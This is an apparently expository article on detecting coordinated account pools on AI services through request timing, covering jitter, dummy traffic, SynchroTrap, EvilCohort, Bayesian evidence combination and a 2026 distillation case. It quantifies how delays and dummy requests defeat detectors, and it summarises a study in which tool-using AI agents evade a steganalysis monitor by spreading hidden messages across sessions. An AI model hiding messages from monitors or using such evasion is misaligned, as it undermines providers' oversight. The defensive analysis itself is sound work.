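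When a model stops responding, thousands of programs may switch to another within seconds, and customers may open new accounts because they think the old ones are broken. The analyst should therefore exclude any ban that coincides with an outage. If three of the 12 bans in the earlier example coincided with outages, and new accounts followed all three, that leaves six reactions to nine bans, which has a probability of about one in 16,000. Among 10,000 candidate pools, about 0.6 would do this by chance, so the result is no longer convincing on its own. A model release is also a public event, so a rapid move to a new model, such as the one by the Chinese AI company MiniMax, is weaker evidence of common control than a reaction to a ban.

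Even a ban on one account may affect several people. If a research group shares the account, its members may each sign up for a new one within minutes of losing access, although nobody controls all the new accounts. A customer banned by mistake may also open a second account immediately because their business depends on the service. The timing would correctly link the two accounts, but the provider should review the original ban before treating the link as a reason to close the second.

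## What random scheduling hides and what it leaves visible

Most of the methods described so far work best when the operator has not tried to disguise the timing. Suppose an operator opens 20 sessions a week on each of two accounts, always starting both at the same time. With a one-minute matching window, an analyst would find about 20 coincidences a week. If each session starts after its own random delay (jitter) of up to an hour, the analyst would typically find only one. Two unrelated accounts with the same 40 working hours average 0.33 coincidences a week, so one coincidence is far too little evidence to link the accounts.

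### Limited delays leave a trace over longer periods

The delay in this example spreads the link over an hour but doesn't remove it. Donoho, Flesia and colleagues (2002), in *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection*, studied the same problem for intruders who log in through a chain of machines. They assumed that an intruder will tolerate only a limited delay. They used wavelets, which separate fast changes in a signal from slow ones, to show that jitter and dummy packets hide the match between two connections over short periods but not over long ones. The result is theoretical and requires connections that last long enough.

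Suppose an operator runs two accounts that do the same jobs, and issues about 20 commands an hour at random moments, day and night. Each command makes both accounts send one request, each after its own random delay of up to an hour. An analyst divides the log into windows of length L and counts each account's requests in each window. The correlation between the two sets of counts is about 0 for unrelated accounts and 1 if the counts rise and fall in exact proportion. For these two accounts, it is 1 − D/(3L), where D is the maximum delay and L is at least as long as D.

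The last column of the table shows roughly how much of the log the analyst needs before an unrelated pair has only a one in 100 billion chance of looking so similar. Comparing all 5 billion pairs among 100,000 accounts requires a test about that strict.

| Window | Correlation | Log needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.02 | 114 days |
| 10 minutes | 0.16 | 13 days |
| 1 hour | 0.67 | 80 hours |
| 1 day | 0.99 | 15 days |

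Counts in one-day windows have the highest correlation, but they require a longer log than one-hour windows because each day provides only one pair of counts. In practice the analyst would need more data than the table shows, because they first have to subtract each account's usual daily and weekly rhythm. Holidays and outages are harder to subtract, and they affect long windows most.

### How the data needed grows with the delay

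Another test tracks how many more requests one account has made than the other. If the operator never issues more than 20 commands in any hour and no delay exceeds an hour, neither account can be more than 20 requests ahead. If the accounts are unrelated and equally busy, each request is equally likely to come from either one, so the lead changes at random and eventually exceeds 20, after an average of 441 (21²) requests. An unrelated pair has a one in 100 billion chance of staying within the limit for about 9,100 requests.

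Such a test detects every linked pair as long as its assumptions hold. *A signal processing perspective to stepping-stone detection* (2006) reports algorithms that do this for network connections when delay or memory is limited, and their probability of wrongly flagging a normal pair falls exponentially.

Both tests become much slower as the permitted delay grows. The correlation test needs about 80 hours of logs with one-hour delays and about 80 days with one-day delays. The running count slows even more, because the number of requests it needs grows with the square of the limit. If two accounts together send 40 requests an hour, one-day delays could put one account 480 requests ahead. The analyst would then need about 4.8 million requests, which the accounts would take almost 14 years to send.

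Human impatience limits how long traffic can be delayed in a network intrusion, because someone typing commands into a distant computer has to see each result before choosing the next command, and even a few seconds' wait is annoying. An operator collecting a million answers to train another model can often let each question wait for hours. The theorem still applies, but the campaign might well be over before an analyst had enough data.

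### What dummy traffic adds

Dummy requests, which the operator sends only to confuse an observer, weaken both tests. If each account adds as many dummy requests as real ones, at times unrelated to the other account, the correlation in one-hour windows falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The analyst then needs about 380 hours of logs instead of 80. The running count fails with fewer dummy requests, because a few dozen unmatched requests on one account can push a linked pair past the limit.

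The amount of dummy traffic needed to completely hide a link depends on how the ordinary traffic behaves. *Packet scheduling against stepping-stone attacks with chaff* (He, Venkitasubramaniam and Tong, 2006) found that if a network sends its packets at random times and an intruder can delay them only for a limited time, the intruder needs a large amount of dummy traffic to evade detection completely. *The Embedding Capacity of Information Flows Under Renewal Traffic* (2011) instead examines how much linked traffic can hide in schedules that look ordinary, and notes that enough perturbation can disguise a flow as traffic with any pattern.

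A simple case shows why busy accounts are a problem for the analyst. Suppose two unrelated accounts each send r requests an hour at random times. If the analyst pairs each request on one account with a separate request on the other within the following D hours, the largest share that can be paired is

rD / (1 + rD)

With ten requests an hour and a one-hour limit, 10/11 of the requests, or 91 percent, can be paired by chance, so finding that share is no evidence of a link. With one request a day and the same limit, only 4 percent can be paired by chance, so a high share would be much stronger evidence.

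Dummy packets cost almost nothing to send on a network, but an AI provider charges for the tokens in a dummy request, and the request counts toward the rate limit that the operator opened extra accounts to get around. Short dummy requests cost less, but a provider can counter them by counting tokens instead of requests.

### Accounts that divide the work

The bounded-delay results require both accounts to do the same jobs or to pass work to each other. In many account pools, each request goes to only one account. If requests arrive independently at a constant average rate and the dispatcher assigns each one to a random account, the accounts' event streams are statistically independent, so no pairwise timing test can distinguish them from unrelated accounts, even without added delay.

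A link reappears if demand changes. Let m be the average number of requests per account in a window, and let c be the typical variation in total demand as a fraction of its average. The correlation between two accounts' counts is then

c²m / (1 + c²m)

If demand varies by 30 percent from hour to hour beyond its usual daily rhythm, the correlation between two accounts' hourly request counts is 0.9 when each gets 100 requests an hour, 0.47 with ten and 0.08 with one. Heavily used accounts in a reseller's pool should therefore be easier to link than lightly used ones. A reseller can do little to smooth out changes in demand, but an operator with a long list of prepared questions can send them at a constant rate.

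### SynchroTrap's limit on the number of accounts

Cao and colleagues expected attackers to spread their accounts' actions over more time or more constraint objects, such as IP addresses. They argue that SynchroTrap, Facebook's system for grouping accounts that act together, would still limit the damage, even if an attacker had unlimited accounts.

If the detection period is a week divided into 168 one-hour matching windows, each account's active hours form a set. SynchroTrap links two accounts that act on the same object if too many of their active hours coincide, so an attacker needs sets that don't overlap too much. At a minimum, no set may contain another. Sperner's theorem gives the largest possible number of sets that meet this condition. With four hours, that number is six, the number of ways to choose two of them. With 168 hours, it is the number of ways to choose 84, which is about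 2 × 10⁴⁹.

This is an upper bound on the number of accounts that can use one IP address without detection, but it has no practical effect because nobody could open anywhere near that many accounts. Cao and colleagues point out that the condition used to derive it is looser than SynchroTrap's rule, and that the two are close only if SynchroTrap's rule allows almost complete overlap. Finding the exact maximum for a stricter rule is, in general, an open mathematical problem.

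Some strict rules do usefully limit how many accounts an operator can run. Suppose each account is active in 40 of the week's 168 hours, and the rule links any pair that shares more than four. An operator could then use at most five accounts on an address without any pair being linked. Six accounts would have 240 active hours between them, 72 more than there are in the week, so the pairs' shared hours would total at least 72. But six accounts form only 15 pairs, which can share at most 60 hours in total if none is to be linked.

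Unrelated accounts would break this rule too. Two accounts that are each active in 40 random hours share 9.5 on average, and about 99 percent of such pairs share more than four. On an address that serves a university or a cloud company, the rule would link nearly everyone, and even faster if customers keep the same office hours.

Relaxing the rule mostly avoids linking innocent customers but removes the limit. If the rule links only accounts that share at least 20 hours, it links about one unrelated pair in 40,000. An operator's 1,000 accounts, if active at unrelated times, would be linked at the same rate, giving about 12 links among almost 500,000 pairs. Any threshold that rarely links strangers will also rarely link accounts whose schedules are statistically the same as those of strangers.

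SynchroTrap may also miss accounts that do the opposite and carry out all their actions in one short burst, because they leave too few actions to compare. To catch these accounts, Cao and colleagues rely on other systems that look for sudden changes in activity.

### Jitter in a laboratory test

Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026), in *Tracing the Chain*, measured how much jitter reduces detection by the neural network ESPRESSO. The network converts each connection's traffic into a list of numbers and is trained to produce similar lists for connections in the same intrusion chain. The researchers tested it on simulated remote logins and set the threshold so that at most one in 100,000 unrelated pairs of connections would count as a match.

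| Disguise | Linked pairs found |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0% |
| As many dummy packets as real ones | 49.6% |
| The same, with a quarter of packets delayed | 16.8% |
| The same, with half of packets delayed | 5.4% |
| The same, with three quarters of packets delayed | 0.4% |

No delay was longer than a second. Every test with delays in this table also included dummy packets, so the table doesn't show what delays would do alone. But even twice as many dummy packets as real ones harmed ESPRESSO's performance less than the delays did, and Mathews and colleagues conclude that ESPRESSO depends heavily on precise timing.

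These figures don't contradict Donoho and colleagues, because Mathews and colleagues did not test wavelet methods, which look for the slower patterns that short delays leave intact. Mathews and colleagues also trained a version of ESPRESSO to compare how traffic changes over time. That version found 94.6 percent of linked pairs in undisguised traffic, but they used the standard version in the tests with delays.

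The false-positive rate could be higher in practice, because all the unrelated pairs came from other simulated intrusions. Real networks also carry web browsing, database queries and ordinary remote logins, some of which might resemble an intruder's traffic. Among 5 billion pairs of accounts, even a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would create 50,000 false links.

ESPRESSO found only 0.4 percent of the linked pairs when the connections hid their data in requests to DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, even with no added disguise. Mathews and colleagues attribute this to the software, which checks for new data at regular intervals and so destroys the original timing pattern. Many legitimate programs on an AI service also check for work at fixed intervals, so the timing of their requests may be weak evidence of who controls them.

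Mathews and colleagues suggest looking for unusually regular traffic as well as for matches, because a disguise can look abnormal. This should work better for a chat account than for an API key, because sending messages at an even rate through the night is odd for a person but normal for a program. A random schedule may also fail to reproduce patterns that unrelated customers share. If nearly every customer in a region goes quiet on a holiday, an account that keeps its usual pace stands out slightly, though it could belong to someone who doesn't observe the holiday.

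### A slow like farm on Facebook

Field evidence comes from like farms, businesses that sell likes for Facebook pages. For *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues created 13 empty pages whose description asked people not to like them. In March 2014 they promoted five through Facebook's own advertising and ordered 1,000 likes for each of the other eight, using four farms in all. Two of the orders brought no likes. The table covers the orders for likes from US users.

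| Farm | Price | Likes delivered | Accounts closed a month later | Precision of clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoostLikes | $190.00 | 621 | 1 | 47% |
| SocialFormula | $69.99 | 738 | 9 | 86% |
| AuthenticLikes | $59.95 | 1,038 | 36 | 98% |
| MammothSocials | $95.00 | 317 | 9 | 90% |

BoostLikes delivered its likes steadily over about two weeks, much as Facebook's advertising did. The other three delivered theirs in bursts. In one AuthenticLikes campaign, more than 700 accounts liked the page within four hours, and no more likes followed.

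Only 0.2 percent of the BoostLikes accounts had been closed a month later, compared with 1.2 to 3.5 percent for the other farms. Slow delivery may have made the accounts harder to find, but BoostLikes was the only slow farm, and its accounts differed in other ways. They had many more friends, many of them within the same network, and had typically liked only 63 pages, while accounts from the other farms had typically liked between 1,200 and 1,800. Real people may also have operated some of the BoostLikes accounts. Any of these differences could explain why Facebook closed so few.

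The last column is weaker evidence about timing than it appears to be, because the experiment compared only which pages accounts had liked. The researchers lacked detailed times. Ikram and colleagues divided the accounts from each farm and a sample of ordinary users into two clusters, using a method similar to those behind CopyCatch and SynchroTrap. For BoostLikes, the cluster labeled as farm accounts contained all 523 real ones but also 588 of the 606 ordinary users. Labeling every account a farm account would have given nearly the same precision, 46 percent, so the method barely separated the two groups. The researchers attribute this failure to BoostLikes accounts liking popular pages that ordinary users also like. The experiment therefore shows that varied targets can defeat clustering, but not that slow timing would have defeated SynchroTrap.

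Buyers do seem to have paid more for slow delivery. BoostLikes charged two to three times as much as the other farms for the same order. But part of the difference may have paid for accounts that look more genuine, and MammothSocials delivered so few likes that each one cost about as much as one from BoostLikes.

### Accounts run by language models

A simple script tends to repeat the same delays and the same text. A language model can vary the timing and text separately for each account, which could remove both kinds of repetition, but it doesn't remove the shared causes of the accounts' activity. If ten agents receive their instructions at the same moment or watch the same news feed, their activity may still rise together, though more loosely than if a script had opened ten sessions in a row.

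*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) tests a detector for a related problem, hidden messages between tool-using AI agents. The detector uses the timing of the agents' actions, surface features of their text and statistics on their tool calls. Agents can evade it by spreading a message over several sessions, and watching them for longer only partly helps. Detecting a message spread over both sessions and principals (the people or organizations the agents work for) remains an open problem.

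The paper proposes two remedies but has tested neither. The first is to keep a summary of each agent's behavior and combine its sessions before running the test. This requires a stable identifier for each agent, which an operator removes by moving agents between accounts, so a provider would first have to link the accounts. The second is to add up weak evidence from successive sessions until it crosses a threshold. This takes longer but can detect patterns too faint to see in one session.

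The experiment concerns hidden messages, not accounts that try to look independent, so its results can't be used as a detection rate for account pools. But in both problems, a test that starts again with each session discards weak evidence that might have become convincing over months.

### What a random schedule cannot hide

A schedule determines when requests arrive but not how much work there is. Suppose an operator wants a million answers in a week and each account is limited to 100 requests an hour. If every account runs day and night, the operator needs at least 60. If each is active for only 40 hours, to resemble an office worker's account, the operator needs at least 250. Adding a dummy request for every real one raises this to 500.

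A larger pool is more likely to contain an account that the provider catches for some other reason. If each account has an independent 1 percent chance of being caught during the week, the provider has a 45 percent chance of catching at least one in a pool of 60 and a 92 percent chance in a pool of 250. It can then look for the rest of the pool by comparing other accounts with the one it caught.

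Random scheduling also leaves total volume visible if the requests share some feature other than timing, such as a prompt template. A million requests with the same template add up to a million whether they arrive in one burst or evenly over the week. Without a shared feature, the provider can't separate these requests from the rest of its traffic to count them.

A deadline limits how far the work can be spread over time. Allowing four weeks instead of one reduces the number of accounts needed, at 40 hours a week each, from 250 to 63, but they must all be active during the same four weeks and may all stop in the fifth. This is weak evidence about any one pair of accounts, which share only a start and an end. It is more informative about a group the analyst has already selected on other grounds, unless the accounts stopped for an innocent reason, such as the end of a university term. A later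 deadline also lets the remaining accounts take over a banned account's work gradually.

Delay slows a task most when each step depends on the one before. An operator can delay a million separate questions and send them in any order, but an agent that writes and tests software needs each answer before it can send its next request. An average delay of 30 minutes per step adds 25 hours to a 50-step task. An operator who passes such a task from one account to another therefore has a strong reason to keep the delays short. These handovers are the closest equivalent on an AI service to an intruder's chain of logins, so the bounded-delay results apply to them most directly.

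## Innocent synchrony and the need for other evidence

An operator can hide the links between accounts, and outside causes can make unrelated accounts look linked. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) uses the term "organic synchronization" for people on social platforms who converge on similar behavior without explicit coordination. On an AI service, much of this synchronization probably has one of seven causes.

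| Cause | Pattern it leaves | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs scheduled on the hour | Requests begin at round times, day and night | How many other scheduled jobs start in the same minute |
| Limits that reset at a fixed time | A burst right after the reset, but only on accounts that had run out | The same accounts on days when they hadn't reached their limits |
| Model releases | Many accounts switch models, most of them in the first days | How soon other customers switched |
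| Outages | Requests fail at the same moment and resume together | Other accounts affected by the outage |
| Classes and hackathons | New accounts from one week, active during the same hours at one address | The same accounts outside the scheduled hours |
| Shared client software | Identical gaps between requests or identical retry delays | Other users of the same version |
| Staff of one company | The same hours, addresses, meetings and holidays | Other pairs of accounts at that company |

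Scheduled jobs on two accounts can match many times and still provide little evidence of a shared controller. Suppose 30 percent of hourly jobs run at minute 0, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 59 minutes. If one account's job runs at minute 0, an unrelated hourly job has a 30 percent chance of matching it, so the likelihood ratio is at most 3.3. At minute 37, the chance is 1.2 percent and the ratio is at most 84. Two hourly jobs set to the same minute coincide 720 times in 30 days, but the repeated matches don't raise the ratio because they all come from one shared setting.

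Client software can have the same effect. If a program checks for work every 60 seconds, each copy checks at its own fixed point in the minute. Two unrelated copies have a one in six chance of checking within five seconds of each other, and if they do, they will do so every minute for as long as both keep running.

A script that waits for a daily quota reset can look like a person starting work. Google's daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific time, which is 9 a.m. in Berlin for most of the year, so the script would appear to follow a Berlin working day in both summer and winter. But it would also run on Sundays, and during the three weeks between the American and European clock changes in March 2026, it would have started at 8 a.m. Berlin time.

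To test whether a shared class explains the coincidences, an analyst can exclude the class hours and count again. If thirty students share a two-hour class every Tuesday, their remaining coincidences should be no more frequent than those of other students at the same university. One person running all thirty accounts would probably keep using them together outside class hours. For accounts at the same company, the analyst can compare one pair of colleagues with other pairs in the office. If two accounts coincide 12 times a week and the other pairs average 11, the match is unremarkable, even if unrelated accounts elsewhere average 0.33.

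A null model for account activity after an outage or release must include the crowd's reaction. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tests such a model for social platforms. The model gives each account new action times, drawn from the times at which all accounts acted on the same item, such as a post or link. An analyst at an AI company could use an outage in place of the post. Suppose 1,000 accounts lose access and 400 of them return within a minute of the recovery. If both accounts in a pair return in that minute, the likelihood ratio for a shared controller is at most 2.5, because an unrelated account would have a 40 percent chance of returning then. If only five accounts return in the 47th minute, including both accounts in the pair, the ratio could be about 200.

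This null model can also hide real pools. If one operator runs most of the accounts that react to an event, the crowd's reaction mainly reflects the operator's schedule, so the timing of the accounts matches no more closely than the model predicts.

The researchers compared four null models on 26 labeled influence campaigns and seven kinds of action. For most kinds of action, the choice of null model changed their prediction of how hard detection would be. Several earlier studies had suggested that different states coordinated their campaigns, but the researchers cite Pantè and colleagues (2025), who found no statistical evidence of this once they included ordinary accounts for comparison.

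### Coordination that breaks no rules

Even when accounts are coordinated, the people behind them may be doing nothing wrong. Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity, meaning that people don't misrepresent who they are, as separate from harm. Activists and fans often coordinate openly and harmlessly, while hate groups can be authentic and harmful. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to avoid government reprisals, so their accounts were inauthentic, but their aims were largely harmless.

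Companies also disagree about particular cases. In June 2020, teenagers organized on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they didn't plan to attend. The reservations inflated the expected attendance and left an embarrassing number of seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the teenagers under its rules on coordinated inauthentic behavior, because they had not used fake accounts or tried to mislead Facebook's users.

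*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows how much coordinated groups can differ within one dataset. The researchers used shared content rather than timing to find 11 groups with 541 accounts in a dataset of 4.5 million posts. They checked 191 of the groups' most widely amplified posts and found 12 misleading ones, all from three groups. The other eight groups mainly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian mobilization, though they may have spread misleading claims in posts the researchers didn't check.

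A classifier can also mistake a legitimate group's activity for a disinformation campaign. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) compares ten state-backed Twitter campaigns with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and random users. Politicians coordinate to pass legislation, and some have staff or software that posts for them. Academics promote the same papers and conferences. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 for new activity by campaigns in the training data. It was 0.71 for unfamiliar campaigns and communities, mainly because the classifier flagged more legitimate activity.

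Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) review earlier work in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* and conclude that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones, or harmless groups from harmful ones. Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that exceptional coordination is always malicious. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) combines content, timing and network evidence but leaves human analysts to decide whether a group is inauthentic.

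An AI provider would face the same problem with volunteers who divide up a public test of a model. Their accounts might start together, use the same template and stop on the same day. The timing can't show whether anyone was evading a limit or a ban, so the provider would need other evidence to find out.

### Combining timing with other evidence

A provider can check whether accounts with matching times also share a payment card, an IP address, a browser or device, or the hash of a prompt. Mannocci and colleagues note that combinations of actions, which researchers have hardly studied, are less likely to match by chance than single actions. Requiring several matches favors precision over recall, as does the aggressive filtering described in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020).

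The simplest way to combine evidence is to multiply the likelihood ratios. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, points out that ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each are equivalent to one piece with a ratio of 10 billion. But this works only if the pieces are independent both when the accounts share a controller and when they don't. *Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009) explains that multiplication fails if an unobserved variable affects several pieces of evidence.

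A shared building is one such variable, because people who work in the same building often share an IP address and keep similar hours. Suppose one unrelated pair of accounts in 1,000 shares an address, always because the owners work in the same building, and one in 1,000 has closely matching hours. If half of the unrelated pairs that share an address also have matching hours, then one unrelated pair in 2,000 matches in both respects. If an operator's accounts always match in both, the combined likelihood ratio is 2,000. Multiplying the two separate ratios of 1,000 would give a million, which would be correct only if the two matches were independent among unrelated pairs.

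If the prior odds of a shared controller are one to a million, multiplying the ratios would give even odds that the accounts share one, when the correct odds are one to 500. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a paper on networks of trust, calls this kind of error double counting.

One remedy is to measure the second ratio among accounts that already share an address. Half of the unrelated pairs in that group have matching hours, so the hours contribute a ratio of only 2, and the correct combined ratio is 1,000 × 2 = 2,000. *A defense of Columbo* similarly suggests treating correlated pieces of evidence as one joint event.

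When there are many pieces of evidence, *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) suggests a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect which evidence. In this example, "same controller" and "same building" would each have arrows to both the address and the hours. For two accounts with different controllers, the probability of both matches is

P(both match) = P(same building) × P(address | same building) × P(hours | same building) + P(different buildings) × P(address | different buildings) × P(hours | different buildings)

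The first product is 0.001 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.0005. The second is zero, because accounts in different buildings never share an address in this example. The total is again one in 2,000.

If the provider has no data on shared buildings, it can avoid counting the common cause twice by using only one of the two ratios. In the example this gives 1,000, which is half the correct value, while multiplying the ratios gives 500 times the correct value. Using one ratio is cautious only if matching hours would still favor common control among accounts at the same address. They might not if the operator's accounts took turns.

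Dependence can also make the product too small. Suppose half of all operators are careless and leave both matches, while the other half hide both. Each match then occurs for 50 percent of operators, so multiplying gives 25 percent for both matches together, although the true figure is 50 percent.

Combining independent kinds of evidence can reveal groups that no single kind would. In their 2026 study of null models, Iannucci and colleagues calculate that combining M independent kinds of action with equally strong signals reduces the strength needed from each by a factor of √M. With four kinds, each signal needs to be only half as strong. Four records of the same building would help much less because they aren't independent.

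### EvilCohort

*EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) links accounts through the machines that connect to them and uses timing only as a later check. It targets criminals who control a limited number of malware-infected computers and use each one to log in to many accounts. Logging in to an account from many computers helps it survive. On a large webmail service, spam accounts accessed from a single IP address typically lasted less than a day, while those accessed from many could last a week.

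The system takes one day of activity and does the following:

1. Record which IP addresses connected to each account.
2. Keep only accounts with more than a set number of addresses.
3. Link accounts that share addresses, and weight each link by the number they share.
4. Find groups of closely linked accounts with the Louvain algorithm.

This method doesn't require the accounts to act at the same time, so it can find a pool whose operator uses one account after another. SynchroTrap could miss such a pool. The researchers tried several minimums on one day of webmail data, during which 170,427 accounts had each sent at least ten emails, most of them spam.

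| Minimum number of addresses | Accounts flagged | Known spam accounts among them | Accounts counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 94,874 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 51,868 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 16,626 | 1.7% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 1,247 | 0% |

They chose a minimum of ten addresses. Flagging every account that met this minimum, without looking for groups, would have been wrong 32 percent of the time.

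The error rates in the table depend on a generous definition of "malicious". The researchers counted a whole group as malicious if at least 10 percent of its accounts were known spam accounts, so a group of 100 accounts with only ten known spammers would contain no errors. Over five months, EvilCohort flagged 1.2 million accounts, of which 1.9 percent were errors by this definition. But on the day EvilCohort flagged them, only 59 percent of these accounts had sent any email that the provider's filter marked as spam. The other 41 percent could include both spammers the filter had missed and innocent users.

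Stringhini and colleagues also applied EvilCohort to logins on four social networks, where they had no labels. It found 83 groups with 111,647 accounts in eight days. To judge these groups, they looked at other evidence, including timing. Ordinary users showed a clear daily rhythm, but the largest group had none, and many smaller ones showed regular bursts. In most groups, sets of IP addresses also became active together.

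The software on the connecting machines also provided evidence. An ordinary user usually connects with a different browser or app from each address, such as one at home and another at work. In the suspicious groups, many addresses often reported exactly the same software, as they would if one program ran on many infected computers.

Five of the 83 groups looked more like ordinary users. Four had only 15 accounts between them and were probably errors. The fifth had 5,727 accounts and showed a mixture of normal daily use and synchronized bursts. The researchers concluded that criminals had probably taken over these accounts while their owners continued to use them. A service can't just suspend such accounts, so it has to reset their passwords, which is expensive.

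People who use Tor could also look like one group, because their traffic reaches the service through the same set of addresses. Stringhini and colleagues suggest comparing a group's addresses with the public list of Tor exits. An AI provider would need a similar check for companies and cloud services. If a company rotates its traffic through a dozen addresses, every employee's account may use all twelve in a day, and EvilCohort would link all of those accounts.

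### Testing a method without knowing who controls the accounts

A provider rarely knows for certain which accounts share a controller. Mannocci and colleagues find that researchers studying social platforms usually validate their methods by checking detected groups for familiar signs of coordination, using public collections of known campaigns, or simulating campaigns.

Checking detected groups can be misleading if the check relies on signs similar to those the method looked for. Iannucci and colleagues found that the groups their methods returned were often more densely connected than chance would predict, even when the methods had failed to find the campaign. A tightly connected group can therefore be real but not be the campaign the investigator is looking for.

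An AI provider could use accounts from earlier takedowns as known examples to test a timing method, but these include only operators it caught. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 operators, 300 synchronize their accounts and 700 don't, and the provider has caught 240 of the 300 and 70 of the 700. A method that detects 90 percent of synchronizing operators and 10 percent of the others would detect 72 percent of the caught operators, but only 34 percent of all 1,000. The takedown records may also wrongly attribute accounts to one controller if the provider banned several operators' accounts as one group.

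Customers with several confirmed keys or organizations provide more reliable labels. A provider can verify common control through contracts and see how the accounts behave over months. But these customers have no reason to hide, so they may use one card, one network and one schedule for everything. A method tested on them will probably seem better at finding evaders than it is. Large companies may also be overrepresented because they are more likely to have contracts that list all their accounts.

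Planted test accounts have known controllers, and the provider can add jitter, change addresses or rotate accounts. But the results depend on how well its staff imagine real operators. The staff may also know how the detection system works and design tests that are unusually easy or hard. An outside team that doesn't know the system would reduce this bias, but a few weeks of testing still won't reproduce an account with a two-year history.

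The provider also needs examples of unrelated accounts that are hard to tell apart. Random pairs make any method look good, because most have little in common. Vargas and colleagues chose politicians and academics for this reason. The provider could use students from the same course, competing companies in one building and customers with the same gateway software, and report the error rate for each group. It should also keep the results from takedowns, confirmed customers and planted accounts separate, because their biases differ.

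### Matching the response to the evidence

How strong the evidence should be depends on what the provider plans to do. *Common or specific source, features or scores* (Boonstra, Meester and Slooten, 2024) describes a general rule, which is to estimate the loss from each action under each hypothesis, weight the losses by the probabilities of the hypotheses, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

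Suppose a provider suspects that one operator is using several accounts to get around its limits. The costs below are invented, and a provider would have to choose its own.

| Action | Cost if one operator runs the accounts to evade limits | Cost if the accounts are unrelated | Best action when the probability of one operator is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | below 9% |
| Monitor the accounts | 10 | 1 | 9–40% |
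| Apply one combined limit | 4 | 5 | 40–71% |
| Require an identity check | 2 | 10 | 71–98% |
| Ban the accounts | 0 | 100 | above 98% |

At a probability of 90 percent, an identity check has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8, while a ban has an expected loss of 10. If the operator could do ten times as much harm, the losses in the second column would be ten times as high, and a ban would be the best action at probabilities above 82 percent.

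With the original costs, the right response to the likelihood ratio of 490 from the earlier examples depends on the other evidence. For a random pair among 100,000 accounts, the probability of a shared controller was only about 0.05 percent, so the provider should do nothing. When payment records had already narrowed the search to 50 accounts, the probability was about 91 percent, which makes an identity check reasonable.

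Boonstra and colleagues prove that using more evidence lowers the expected loss from decisions or leaves it unchanged, although it can lead to a worse decision in a particular case. They therefore reject Neumann and Ausdemore's argument against forensic scores. In their view, using a score is better than ignoring it, even though it contains less information than the full data. Their proof requires correctly updated probabilities, so it doesn't justify counting the same evidence twice.

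A combined limit is easy to reverse but can be severe. If a provider mistakes a class of thirty students for one operator, each student gets a thirtieth of a normal allowance. An identity check would usually separate them, because thirty people can show thirty different documents. But an operator can pay strangers to pass the check, and some innocent users lack the required documents or have good reasons to remain anonymous. A company's employees might all pass it as different people even though the company decides what their accounts do.

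Before banning accounts, a reviewer should ask whether they share a controller and whether that controller has broken a rule. The reviewer also needs to see the evidence against the link, such as a shared building or outage that could explain the timing, and other time windows in which the accounts' activity doesn't match. The reviewer should decide on each account separately, because one false link can put a whole group of strangers under suspicion. If an account was stolen, the remedy is a new password or key rather than a ban.

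A customer who appeals can supply facts that the provider doesn't have, such as a course timetable or a contract with a software supplier. The notice therefore has to tell the customer that the provider linked their account to others, and roughly why. It can do this without naming the other customers or revealing the exact thresholds. If an appeal shows that a link was false, the provider should check every other account it connected through that link.

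Linking accounts reduces users' privacy even if the provider takes no further action. Someone may keep a work account separate from one they use to ask about an illness, and a correct link would reveal to the provider's staff that both belong to the same person. Mannocci and colleagues warn that people with political reasons for anonymity could be exposed and that others could misuse detection tools to silence minorities. A provider can reduce these risks by comparing only accounts that other evidence has already made suspicious, limiting which staff can see the links, and deleting links it can't confirm within a fixed time.

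## What AI companies have reported

Most of what AI companies have published about account pools concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling its model Claude, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese lab that wants millions of Claude's answers therefore needs accounts that hide who is using them.

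On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted weeks to months. The role of timing differed between campaigns.

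| Lab | Exchanges | Timing evidence | Evidence that identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic across accounts | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | None reported | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | A switch to a new model within 24 hours, and a match with the company's product plans | Request metadata and infrastructure indicators |

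Anthropic used request metadata (information that accompanies a prompt, such as details of the software that sent it) but doesn't specify which details. It also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

### What timing contributed

Anthropic reports synchronized activity across accounts in only one of the three cases, DeepSeek's. It lists "identical patterns, shared payment methods, and coordinated timing" and concludes that the operator was probably load balancing, that is, distributing requests among accounts to get more answers, make the service more reliable and avoid detection.

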